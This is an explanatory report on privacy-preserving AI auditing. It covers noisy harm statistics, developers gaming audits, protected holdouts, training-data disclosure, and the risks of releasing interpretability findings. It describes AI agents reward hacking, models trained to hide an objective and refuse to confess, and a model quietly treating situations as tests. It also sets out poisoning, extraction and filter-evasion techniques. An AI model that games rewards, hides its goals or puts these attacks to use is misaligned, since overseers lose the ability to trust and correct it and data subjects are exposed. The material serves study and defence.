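The noisy count for a category with one failure exceeds this limit only about 8% of the time, so the auditor will miss most of these failures. If the auditor publishes one noisy count for all ten categories together, the count for the ten failures exceeds the limit 97% of the time. The auditor then knows that the model sometimes fails, but not in which categories.

### How a developer could exploit poor visibility

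So far the developer has played no part, but one that expects an audit may change what it repairs. Burnat and Davidson model this as a game with three steps:

1. The auditor announces how it will divide two limited resources among several harm statistics. One is the privacy budget, which determines how accurate each statistic will be. The other is follow-up, meaning the staff and enforcement effort that the auditor will devote to problems it finds.
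2. The developer sees this plan and decides how much repair work to do on each kind of harm. It wants to keep both the cost of repairs and the harm visible to the auditor low.
3. The auditor publishes the noisy statistics and follows them up as announced.

The developer keeps repairing a problem until the effort of further repair would outweigh the resulting reduction in harm the auditor can see. It therefore does more work where the auditor sees harm clearly, and leaves more harm elsewhere.

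Burnat and Davidson measure the result with what they call the observability gap. For each kind of harm, they multiply the harm left after repairs by its importance to society and by how poorly the auditor sees it. They then add up the results:

*B* = Σ *w*ⱼ × (1 − πⱼαⱼ) × *g*ⱼ.

Here *w*ⱼ is the importance of harm *j*, *g*ⱼ is the amount of that harm left after repairs, and πⱼ is the share of follow-up that harm receives. The clarity score αⱼ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the noisy statistic's detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate. In the example with rare failures, the score is about 0.03 for one failure and 0.96 for ten.

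In their worked example, three kinds of harm start at 1 each, but harm A is three times as important as B or C. The auditor has a total epsilon of 3 and compares two plans:

| Plan | Harm | Share of follow-up | Epsilon | Clarity | Harm left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | A, B and C (each) | 1/3 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.838 |
| Weighted | A | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.909 | 0.687 |
| Weighted | B and C (each) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.259 | 0.952 |

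The equal plan gives a gap of 3.308. Under the weighted plan it is

3 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.909) × 0.687 + 2 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.259) × 0.952 ≈ 2.742,

which is about 17% lower. The developer repairs more of harm A and less of B and C, so the total harm, ignoring importance, actually rises slightly from 2.51 to 2.59. If the developer had kept its repairs as they were under the equal plan, the gap would have been about 2.73. The improvement in this example therefore comes from the auditor seeing the most important harm more clearly. The developer's response makes the gap slightly worse.

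Burnat and Davidson prove that the response widens the gap in a simple case with two equal harms, if the developer uses its whole repair budget and the harm that is harder to see counts for at least as much in the formula. Repairs have diminishing returns, so moving work from the less visible harm to the more visible one adds more harm than it removes. The response can help in other cases, such as when the auditor sees the most important harm best.

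Burnat and Davidson show that giving the most privacy budget to the largest harms can also fail. In their counterexample, two harms are equally large and equally important, but the statistic for one needs less of the budget to become clear. Moving some of the budget to the other statistic reduces the gap.

The proposed method, Strategic Private Audit Design, starts with some plan, calculates the developer's best response, and finds the small change to the plan that would reduce the gap most. It makes that change and repeats the process until there is little left to gain. In simulations with a total epsilon of at least 0.5, the method reduced the gap by 5% to 14% compared with an equal split when all harms were equally important, and by 20% to 44% when they weren't. In the unequal case, it also beat a split by importance by 13% to 20%, which is the auditor's gain from anticipating the developer's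 response. At a total epsilon of 0.1, all the plans did about equally well.

All these results come from synthetic data and a single round of auditing, and nobody has shown that real developers respond this way. The method needs an estimate of the developer's repair costs, which regulators may not have. It also assumes that clarity doesn't depend on how much harm is left, although large harms are easier to detect through noise.

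Burnat and Davidson also assume that a regulator or trusted service adds the noise and that the developer can't change it. If the developer controlled the noise, it could hide whatever it liked and say the noise was needed for privacy. An auditor should therefore be able to check how the noise was produced before relying on results from the developer's own system.

### Gaming regular checks

Some laws require checks over many years. For example, under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must keep monitoring them after release. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that files 12 reports, one every six months. Each report gives a rate, such as the share of decisions that meet a standard, and the number of cases it covers. The auditor learns the true rate only for the periods it checks.

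The auditor objects if the reported rate *p* differs from the truth by more than

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of cases. For a rate of 50%, this margin is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100. A company that exaggerates by 5 points will therefore get caught if it reports on 1,000 cases, but can get away with it by reporting on 100.

The table shows when three audit policies caught three kinds of cheating:

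| What the company does | Auditor checks every third report | Same, but rejects samples under 500 | Auditor checks reports 5 and 9, and every later report after a suspicious gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds 5 points to every report | Report 3 | Report 3 | Report 5 |
| Adds 5 points and cuts the sample to 100 | Never | Report 3 | Never |
| Adds 5 points only when it expects no check | Never | Never | Never |

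A minimum sample size stops the second kind of cheating, but it would also reject honest reports about groups with fewer than 500 members, for which noise already makes audits least reliable. Burnat and Davidson didn't add privacy noise to the reports, but an auditor who did would need a wider margin. With an epsilon of 0.5, the margin for 100 cases would grow from 9.8 to about 11 points.

The third kind of cheating depends on knowing the schedule. When the simulated auditor randomly chose four rounds to check and kept them secret, it caught both a company that always exaggerated and one that guessed when the checks would come. It did so in all 30 runs, on average by about the third report. An auditor could also keep secret how it divides its follow-up work, to make it harder for the developer to respond, though neither study tests that.

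The benchmark doesn't include fines, profits or damage to a company's reputation, so it can't show which kinds of cheating would be profitable or how common they are. It also assumes that the auditor learns the exact truth from every check, which makes cheating easier to catch than it would be in practice.

### Using noise to protect a hidden test

A developer can fit its model to a test without seeing the questions, by repeatedly changing the model and keeping the changes that raise its score. Some of these changes raise the score only because they happen to suit the questions in that test. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes how scores on public leaderboards can keep rising this way while the models' true performance stays the same.

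The risk grows with the number of scores reported. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that solve abstract puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the problem with random data. They created 20,000 records with 10,000 characteristics each, labeled each record by a virtual coin toss, and set aside half the records as a hidden test, or holdout. No model can truly predict such labels more than 50% of the time. They then built a model from 500 characteristics that seemed related to the label in both halves. Its accuracy on the hidden test was over 63%, because they had already used that test to choose the characteristics.

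Their solution, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the developer and the hidden test. The developer can do anything with the training data. When it wants to check a result, such as a model's accuracy, the program follows these steps:

1. It calculates the result on both the training data and the hidden test.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, to which it has added some noise.
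3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training result. The developer learns only that the two results are close.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the hidden result with fresh noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points. If a model scores 80% in training and 78% on the hidden test, the developer will usually receive the answer 80%. If a model scores 90% in training and 79% on the hidden test, the developer will receive an answer close to 79% and use one unit of its budget.

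The program satisfies differential privacy for the hidden test, so no single question can have much influence on the answers. A developer can't use the answers to fit its model to those particular questions. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment with Thresholdout, the developer no longer got a misleadingly high score. In another experiment, where some characteristics did predict the label, the developer could still find a good model.

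The budget limits only how often the developer can submit results that fail on the hidden test, so a developer whose results rarely fail can ask a huge number of questions. But by the formula that Dwork and colleagues prove, guaranteeing answers to 1,000 questions to within 10 percentage points, with a budget of 10 and 95% confidence, would take about 17 million records. They say the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and their own experiments worked with 10,000 hidden records. AI evaluations with a few hundred prompts are much smaller still, so an auditor would have to use Thresholdout without a useful guarantee.

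The method also assumes that the developer has a comparable result of its own. Safety tests often have no matching training data, but Dwork and colleagues note that any other estimate can replace the training result. An auditor could ask the developer to predict its model's failure rate and then confirm predictions that were close enough. The method doesn't help if the developer obtains the questions themselves, for example by recording them when the auditor sends them to its model. Preventing that requires other methods, including cryptography.

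For leaderboards, Hardt and Avrim Blum designed a simpler method called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best. It works well when there is one overall score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the protection weakens when users can rank models by several criteria, because many more models can then be the best at something.

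With a fixed number of criteria, the required test size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the required test size grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of systems that sent each question to one of two models at random, then used the published results to combine these systems into a final one. The final system never came first on fresh questions, so it was a false winner whenever it came first on the reused ones. This happened in 48.5% of trials on average when the benchmarks published only new records in the overall score, and in 95.2% when they published the results on each task for every system that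 no earlier one had beaten on every task.

Ordinary developers may not attempt an attack like Allouah and Duchi's, which used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions per benchmark. Allouah and Duchi also cite a study of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe distortion from repeated scores. An auditor who tests each new model once faces little risk. The risk is greater if developers can request scores as often as they like and get a separate result for each hazard. An auditor could give them only an overall score, but that would make it harder for them to tell which safeguards to fix.

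## Releasing facts about training data

A model trained on the test questions can do well on a hidden test, however carefully the auditor reports the scores. An auditor needs facts about the training data to find out whether this happened. Auditors also use these facts to look for hazardous material, copyrighted works and personal data.

### What auditors ask for

The requests below run from the least revealing to the most revealing.

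| What the developer releases | What an auditor can check | What it could give away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Categories of source and their shares | Which hazardous subjects the data cover, and which languages or groups they neglect | Part of the recipe, to competitors |
| Filtering rules | Whether the developer tried to remove hazardous, illegal or personal material | How to write text that gets through |
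| Named datasets and websites | Whether the developer probably collected a given copyright holder's work | Where to plant text |
| Search over the whole collection | Whether it contains a particular book, person or test question | Single records, one search at a time |
| The records themselves | All of this, and problems that nobody thought to search for | Everything |

Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar scale for outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities. At the lowest level, the developer lists the topics and websites it excluded and the dual-use topics (with both peaceful and harmful uses) it kept. At the next level, it adds the share of dual-use material and an estimate of how much got past the filters. The fullest level includes the exact composition, the selection process and controlled searches.

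Facts about training data can't show for certain how a model behaves. Cen and Alur point out that developers can train very different models on the same data, so an auditor's findings about the data are a reason to run further tests. For example, if the data includes many virology papers, an evaluator has reason to test the model on virology.

A tool for searching training data can expose records even if it returns only the number of matches. Suppose someone searches for "Jane Doe's phone number is" followed by each digit from 0 to 9. If the data contains her number in that form, one of the ten searches finds a match, and the person moves on to the second digit. Finding a ten-digit number this way takes at most 100 searches, while guessing the whole number at once could take up to ten billion.

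The interface could withhold counts below ten documents, but then a novelist couldn't find out whether the developer had used her book, which may appear only once. It would be safer for an auditor to run the search for her and report only on her book.

### Membership inference and extraction

A trained model can reveal some of its training data even if the developer releases no facts about that data. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether the developer trained on it. In extraction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce records that the attacker doesn't have.

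Membership inference works because models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017) trained imitation models on data they controlled to learn how this confidence differs between records used in training and other records. They then attacked models that Google's commercial service had trained on shopping records, with a median accuracy of 94%, compared with 50% for guessing.

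It is harder to tell whether a language model was trained on a particular document, because most documents appear only a few times among billions in the training data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues attacked models with up to 12 billion parameters and did barely better than guessing in most settings. This is a problem for copyright holders who hope to prove from the outside that a developer used their work.

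Extraction has worked better. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) checked 1,800 suspicious outputs from GPT-2 and confirmed that 604 contained text memorised from its training data, including some names and contact details. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries.

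*Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine, 2025) warns that a model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another, and proposes a measure that doesn't depend on any particular attack. In each training step, every record pushes the model's weights in some direction, and the measure compares that push with the pushes from other records. For a model with a single weight, it is roughly the square of the record's push divided by the sum of the squares of all the other records' pushes.

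Suppose that in one training step, 19 records push a weight up by 1 and one record pushes it down by 5. Each record's score is its squared push divided by the sum of the other records' squared pushes, so the odd record scores 25/19 ≈ 1.3 and each of the others scores 1/(18 + 25) ≈ 0.02. Abdelghafar and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the finished model reveals about whether a record was in the training data, and the limit rises with the record's total score over all training steps. A sentence giving the date of the Battle of Waterloo should score low, since many other records push the same way. An auditor could use the scores to find the people whose records are most exposed, but should not publish them, because an attacker could use them to choose targets.

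### Where census methods fit

Disclosure control works well for facts about people and documents because the secret concerns one record, while the published figure covers many. Suppose a developer uses differential privacy with an epsilon of 0.5 to report how many of a billion documents contain a phone number. The noise has a typical error of 2.8 documents, which would be too small to notice here, although the same amount ruined the results for a category of 20 test prompts.

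The developer must decide what counts as one record. Someone who wrote 1,000 forum posts gets very little protection if each post counts separately. To protect all of that person's posts together, the developer must make the noise 1,000 times larger, which raises the typical error to about 2,800 documents, still only 0.0003% of the collection.

Adding noise to the counts doesn't stop the model from repeating what it memorised, so the model may need its own checks. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents software that applies statistical disclosure control to models instead of tables, for use in secure facilities where approved researchers work with confidential records. One part assesses how vulnerable a chosen training method leaves the model, and another runs simulated attacks on the finished model before release.

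### Poisoning and named sources

Auditors can't obscure the names of data sources by adding noise, because a source is either in the training data or not. An auditor who added a few false names to a list of websites would be falsely accusing the developer of scraping them, and copyright holders could no longer rely on the list. To avoid identifying a source, the auditor can only name a broader category, such as "forums", or leave the source out.

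Collection times matter as much as names when deciding what to release. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied datasets built from copies of Wikipedia that the site made on a predictable schedule. Editors usually remove malicious changes quickly, but any change present when a page is copied stays in the dataset. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English documents if nothing else prevented it. They also found that about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large public collections. Copying pages in a random order, or giving editors time to remove malicious changes first, makes knowing the schedule much less useful to an attacker.

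An attacker may need to control very little of the training data. In 2025 experiments, 250 documents compromised models of every size tested, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The planted behaviour was simple, as the models just produced gibberish when given a trigger phrase. It is less clear that so few documents could teach a model something more complicated.

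Giving auditors a random sample of the records would do little to catch such an attack. If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, an auditor who reads a million of them has only a 22% chance of seeing even one:

1 − (1 − 250/10⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.22.

Filtering rules may need more protection than figures on how much of the training data comes from each source. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, only 5.5% of the planted comments that survived conversion to plain text passed the filters. An attacker who knew the rules well enough to get every comment past them would need about 10,000 attempts to place 250 documents, instead of roughly 190,000. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing how often a filter fails and sharing the rule itself only with auditors.

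A list of sources can also leak by accident. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet of sites that workers should use or avoid while helping to refine Anthropic's model. The spreadsheet, reportedly made by the contractor Surge AI, stayed in an open online folder until a news outlet pointed this out.

### Copying the data mix

Competitors are more interested in proportions. Finding a good mix of web pages, code, books and other text takes expensive trial and error, but it can make training much faster. In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie, Pham and colleagues changed only the proportions of the sources in a public dataset. A model trained on the original mix needed 2.6 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy as theirs.

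Developers can keep the mix of training data only partly secret, because outsiders can infer some of it. Language models come with a tokenizer, a program that splits text into words and fragments. Developers usually build it by repeatedly merging the most common pairs of characters or fragments in a sample of text, so the order of the merges depends on the sample. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used that order to estimate that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English. The tokenizer's sample may differ from the model's training data, so this figure is only indirect evidence of the mix.

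### What the EU and California require

The EU and California both require developers to publish facts about training data, and both let them stay vague.

| | EU training summary | California's AB 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covers | General-purpose models on the EU market | Generative AI offered to Californians |
| Applies from | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | January 2026 |
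| Size of the data | One of three bands for each type of data | Ranges or estimates |
| Sources | Large public datasets and the most important scraped websites by name, the rest in general terms | General description |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself |

The EU rules are a clear case of coarsening. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a developer reports the size of its text data as less than 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The upper limit of the middle range is 10,000 times the lower limit. Developers don't have to give the exact mix of data. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for choosing these ranges over the precise figures Open Future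 had proposed.

There is also a kind of minimum cell size, which lets small sources go unnamed. Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. Wikipedia supplied 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so a dataset with a similar share would not normally have to be named. For data licensed from copyright holders, developers say only that they have such licences and what types of content the licences cover, such as text or images. They name other private datasets only if the public already knows about them.

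The most specific part of the disclosure is the list of scraped websites, which comes with the months of collection. Developers publish the list once the model is on the market, so it describes a past crawl. Someone who wants to poison training data could still use it to guess which sites the developer will scrape again.

The Commission recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped a site that is not on the list. Anyone who could ask about thousands of these sites could work out which ones a developer had scraped, so a cautious developer might answer questions about a site only from its owner.

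California's law applies to more than the large developers. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, advises companies that build their own generative AI or materially modify someone else's to check whether the law covers them. The exemptions are narrow and apply to systems used solely for security, flying aircraft or national defence. According to the legal think tank LawAI, developers must describe the general sources of their data and how the datasets serve the system's purpose.

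### What developers have published

At first, small developers published most of the training-content summaries in Europe. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a Microsoft document with a similar layout. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

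The five documents could earn up to 242 points for how complete, clear and usable their information was. The Swiss model Apertus got 93% for transparency and Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33%. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft answered that it follows the laws on personal information.

A high score doesn't always mean that readers learn much. Bria AI got 87% for a model trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information. The score measures how well a developer filled in the template, and an auditor looking for hazardous material might find almost nothing useful in one with a perfect score.

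The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that most large developers had published summaries by then, but not all were helpful. Google published single documents for whole families of models that it had trained in different ways, whereas Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that often revealed important differences between models. The lab later counted 80 summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*.

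The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

In California, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google posted documents by the deadline, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, while xAI sued to have the law declared unconstitutional. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first documents from OpenAI and Anthropic are broad and avoid details of particular datasets. Both companies said their data may include copyrighted material, according to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A copyright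 holder can't do much with that answer, because it would be true of almost any large collection of web pages.

### Saying what was left out

A coarse fact can be more useful than a long form if it answers a question that people have. Suppose a developer announces that it removed cyberattack material from the training data of its new model to limit misuse. It adds that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, and that its previous model scored 30%. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

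Regulators and customers learn from the announcement what the developer removed, why, and how much difference it made. Poisoners learn almost nothing, because the announcement doesn't name any websites, describe the filter or show any documents. Attackers are probably more interested in the scores than in the fact about the data, since the scores show that the model is still good at hacking.

The scores also show that the removal only modestly reduced the new model's lead over the old one, from 60 points to 50. Most of the skill may come from ordinary programming knowledge, or the filter may have missed a lot of attack material. An auditor could begin to tell which from an estimate of how much of that material remained, based on a sample checked by hand. The developer could publish that estimate too without exposing the collection.

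### Proving a claim without showing the data

Outsiders have to take a statement about removed material on trust, unless the developer can prove it. Cryptographers have worked out ways to do this without handing over the data. The developer starts by committing to a fixed collection:

1. It turns each document into a short fingerprint, using a function that gives a different result if even one letter changes.
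2. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one is left.
3. It publishes that last fingerprint, and from then on it can't swap a document without someone noticing.

The developer can later prove that a certain document is in the collection by revealing only the fingerprints needed to recalculate the final one, about 30 for a billion documents.

A claim about the whole collection needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that produces such proofs. The developer proves that it trained its model on the committed data and that a check on those data, such as a search for a copyrighted work, gave the reported result. The researchers demonstrated the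 system on image classifiers and recommendation systems, which are far smaller than leading language models.

The main obstacle to going further is the computing time these proofs require. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per step. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years. Charnock and colleagues also think that these tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

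*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes an approach that takes less computation. The developer gives a checker the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. A model usually does especially well on text it has just seen, so the checker can test whether each copy fits the developer's account of the data used just before it was saved. The data can be kept from the public, but the checker has to see them.

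Even a flawless proof covers only the calculation that someone chose to run. A search for exact copies of a test question misses paraphrases and translations, and a proof that a filter found no attack material doesn't show that the filter can detect it. If the developer proves facts about a collection but doesn't prove that the model was trained only on that collection, the model may also have been trained on other data. Training on text written by another AI model can also give the model knowledge from documents that the developer left out.

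A proof also doesn't make the answer safer to publish. If a developer proves that it scrapes a certain forum every March, an attacker who wants to poison the training data learns what a plain statement would have revealed, and can be more confident that it is true.

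## Releasing interpretability findings

Facts about training data show what a developer put into a model, but not what the model learned. To find that out, auditors can try to link the model's activations (the numbers it computes for each query) to its behaviour.

### What a finding consists of

AI agents sometimes cheat to get a high score on a task, which researchers call reward hacking. In September, the interpretability company Goodfire reported an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) also presents probes, small programs that read the signal while the agent works.

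Such a signal is often a direction, a list of numbers as long as the list of activations at one point in the model. (A feature is a similar pattern that seems to stand for a single concept.) A simple probe multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. With a toy direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8), activations of (2, 5, 1) give

0.6 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0,

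while activations of (−1, 4, 0.5) give −0.2. If the threshold is 1.5, the probe flags only the first case. Real models have thousands of activations at each point.

A probe can succeed for the wrong reason, for example if the agent cheated only on coding tasks and the direction might therefore stand for code instead of cheating. Researchers therefore also use steering, which means changing the activations along the direction, to see whether the behaviour changes. They then state in words that the agent is likely to cheat when this signal is strong and that weakening the signal makes cheating rarer.

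### Claims and artefacts

An auditor can release each part of a finding as a claim, which readers can weigh, or as an artefact, which they can use. (The examples are invented.)

| Part of the finding | As a claim | As an artefact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction | The model has an internal signal for cheating | The thousands of numbers that define it |
| Probe | It catches 90% of cheating, with false alarms on 1% of honest work | The direction, the threshold and the code |
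| Steering | Weakening the signal makes cheating rarer | The settings, or a copy of the model with the change built in |
| Description in words | A summary of what the signal seems to stand for | The tool that turns activations into text, with its raw output |

An interpretability artefact is useful only to someone who can read or change the model's activations. If a model is available only through a company's service, only the developer, auditors with deep access and anyone who steals the weights can do this. Anyone can do it if the weights are public, and people have already used published activation directions to weaken the safeguards of open-weight models.

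Publishing only a claim about a finding gives an attacker less to work with than publishing the artefact behind it, but outsiders have to take the claim on trust. Someone with the model's weights may also be able to rebuild the artefact from the claim, especially if the auditor explains their method.

### The auditing game on hidden objectives

The best-known test of whether deeper access helps auditors is a game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises the design:

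1. A red team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. Developers use a scoring program called a reward model to train language models, and this one had known biases. The language model learned to exploit them.
2. The red team also trained the model not to reveal the objective.
3. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, audited the model. They could draw on behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

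The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team had only API access and failed.

It is hard to tell how much of this success came from looking inside the model. Google DeepMind's account mainly credits the samples of training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) mentions both the weights and the data. The losing team had neither, so the game can't show how much each contributed. It also involved only one model and four teams. Even if access made no difference, and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with API access.

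Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, confirmed this by testing, and then uncovered the hidden goal.

With newer tools, auditors can sometimes work without the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made of two copies of a model trained together. One copy turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In a test on a deliberately misaligned model, auditing agents with this tool did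 better than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the training data. Anthropic also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

### When internal tools don't help

A larger experiment gave less encouraging results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of a language model and trained each version not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each one, with a different extra tool each time, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

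| Extra tool | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model writes varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without access to the model's internals, but required more control over the input than a normal chat window gives. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some versions. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for versions trained on documents describing the behaviour and with the simpler of two methods to prevent confessions. They made almost no difference for versions trained on example conversations.

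Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not use well. It used the tools too little, couldn't tell useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might do better. But steering with an "honesty" direction made the audits worse, which is a warning to anyone who publishes a direction with an attractive name.

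The auditing game supports giving auditors more than API access, but AuditBench suggests that a published artefact may not help them much until somebody has tested it in a complete audit.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Before today's chatbots existed, researchers worried that explanations of a model's decisions could leak information. They studied smaller models that decide on loans or label images, and the explanations a company might attach to each decision. The simplest kind of explanation is a gradient, which shows how much the output would change if each input changed slightly.

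*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that gradients can reveal the whole model. If a lender's score is 3 × income − 2 × debt, the gradient for every applicant is (3, −2), which gives both of the model's coefficients. If the score used 1,000 inputs, an attacker would need 1,000 queries to recover the model from scores alone, but only one gradient.

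The attack also works on networks with one hidden layer. Such a network acts as a different linear model in each region of its input space, depending on which hidden units are switched on. The attacker moves along a line through the possible inputs until the gradient changes. If the gradient is (3, 1) on one side and (5, −4) on the other, the unit that switched has weights of either (2, −5) or (−2, 5), and a later step determines which.

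A network with 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units has 100,100 weights. An attacker who sees only the score gets one number per query, so recovering the weights takes roughly 100,000 queries. Each gradient contains 1,000 numbers, so about 100 gradient queries could be enough in principle, and the method of Milli and colleagues comes close to that.

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) surveys this attack and 24 later studies. It reports that in one of Milli's experiments, a copy of a model that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when they returned only the model's answer. Larger models take far more queries to copy. In a later study, an attacker with gradients needed 2.5 million queries to reach 81% accuracy on small colour photographs, while an attacker without them needed 20 million.

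These results don't carry over directly to an auditor who publishes one direction from a large language model. A direction with 8,000 numbers is about a ten-millionth the size of a model with 70 billion weights, so it reveals very little of the model. The danger is what people can do with the direction. An interface that returns gradients for any query an auditor sends is much closer to the case that Milli and colleagues studied. Oksuz and colleagues also note that researchers have hardly studied such attacks on language models.

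### Revealing people's records

Explanations can also show whether a developer trained a model on someone's record. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) reports that gradients tend to vary more between inputs when a record lies near the boundary between two decisions. Training pushes that boundary away from the training records, so large variation suggests that the record wasn't used in training.

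The attacker calculates the variation by adding the squared differences from the average. This gives 0.02 for the explanation (0.2, 0.1, 0) and 4.5 for (2, −1, 0.5). With a threshold of 1, the attacker guesses that the developer trained on the first record but not on the second.

Some explanations expose training data directly by listing the records that most influenced a decision. Shokri and colleagues could recover nearly all the training records from such explanations when the datasets had many characteristics per record. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so members of minorities were at particular risk.

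As with the census, an attack is worrying only to the extent that it beats what attackers could do anyway. Oksuz and colleagues recommend running each attack with and without the explanation, keeping everything else the same, but many studies don't do this. In one of them, an attacker correctly identified 22 to 37 of every 1,000 training records while wrongly flagging only 1 of every 1,000 records that weren't in the training data. Further tests showed that part of this success came from a better way of querying the model, which would have worked without explanations.

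An explanation of a model's prediction can reveal private information about a person even if the developer never used that person's records in training. Shapley values, a common type of explanation, divide a prediction among the inputs. If a simple scoring model adds half a point for every $1,000 of income, and applicants earn $40,000 on average, then an applicant whose report credits income with 10 points earns $20,000 more than average, or $60,000. Real models are more complicated, but Luo and colleagues partly recovered people's private inputs from explanations produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM services.

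Differential privacy in training protects only the training records, so an auditor who illustrates a finding with one person's case should treat the explanation as that person's data. The same goes for written descriptions of activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions could include a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.

### Adding noise to a direction

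Adding noise to explanations protects training records fairly well. Oksuz and colleagues report that *DeepLeak* (2026), by Benhmida and colleagues, cut leakage about training records by 46.5% to 95% by adding noise to explanations and removing or limiting some of their values. The explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. But another team's small changes to explanations lowered the accuracy of attackers' copies of the model by less than one percentage point.

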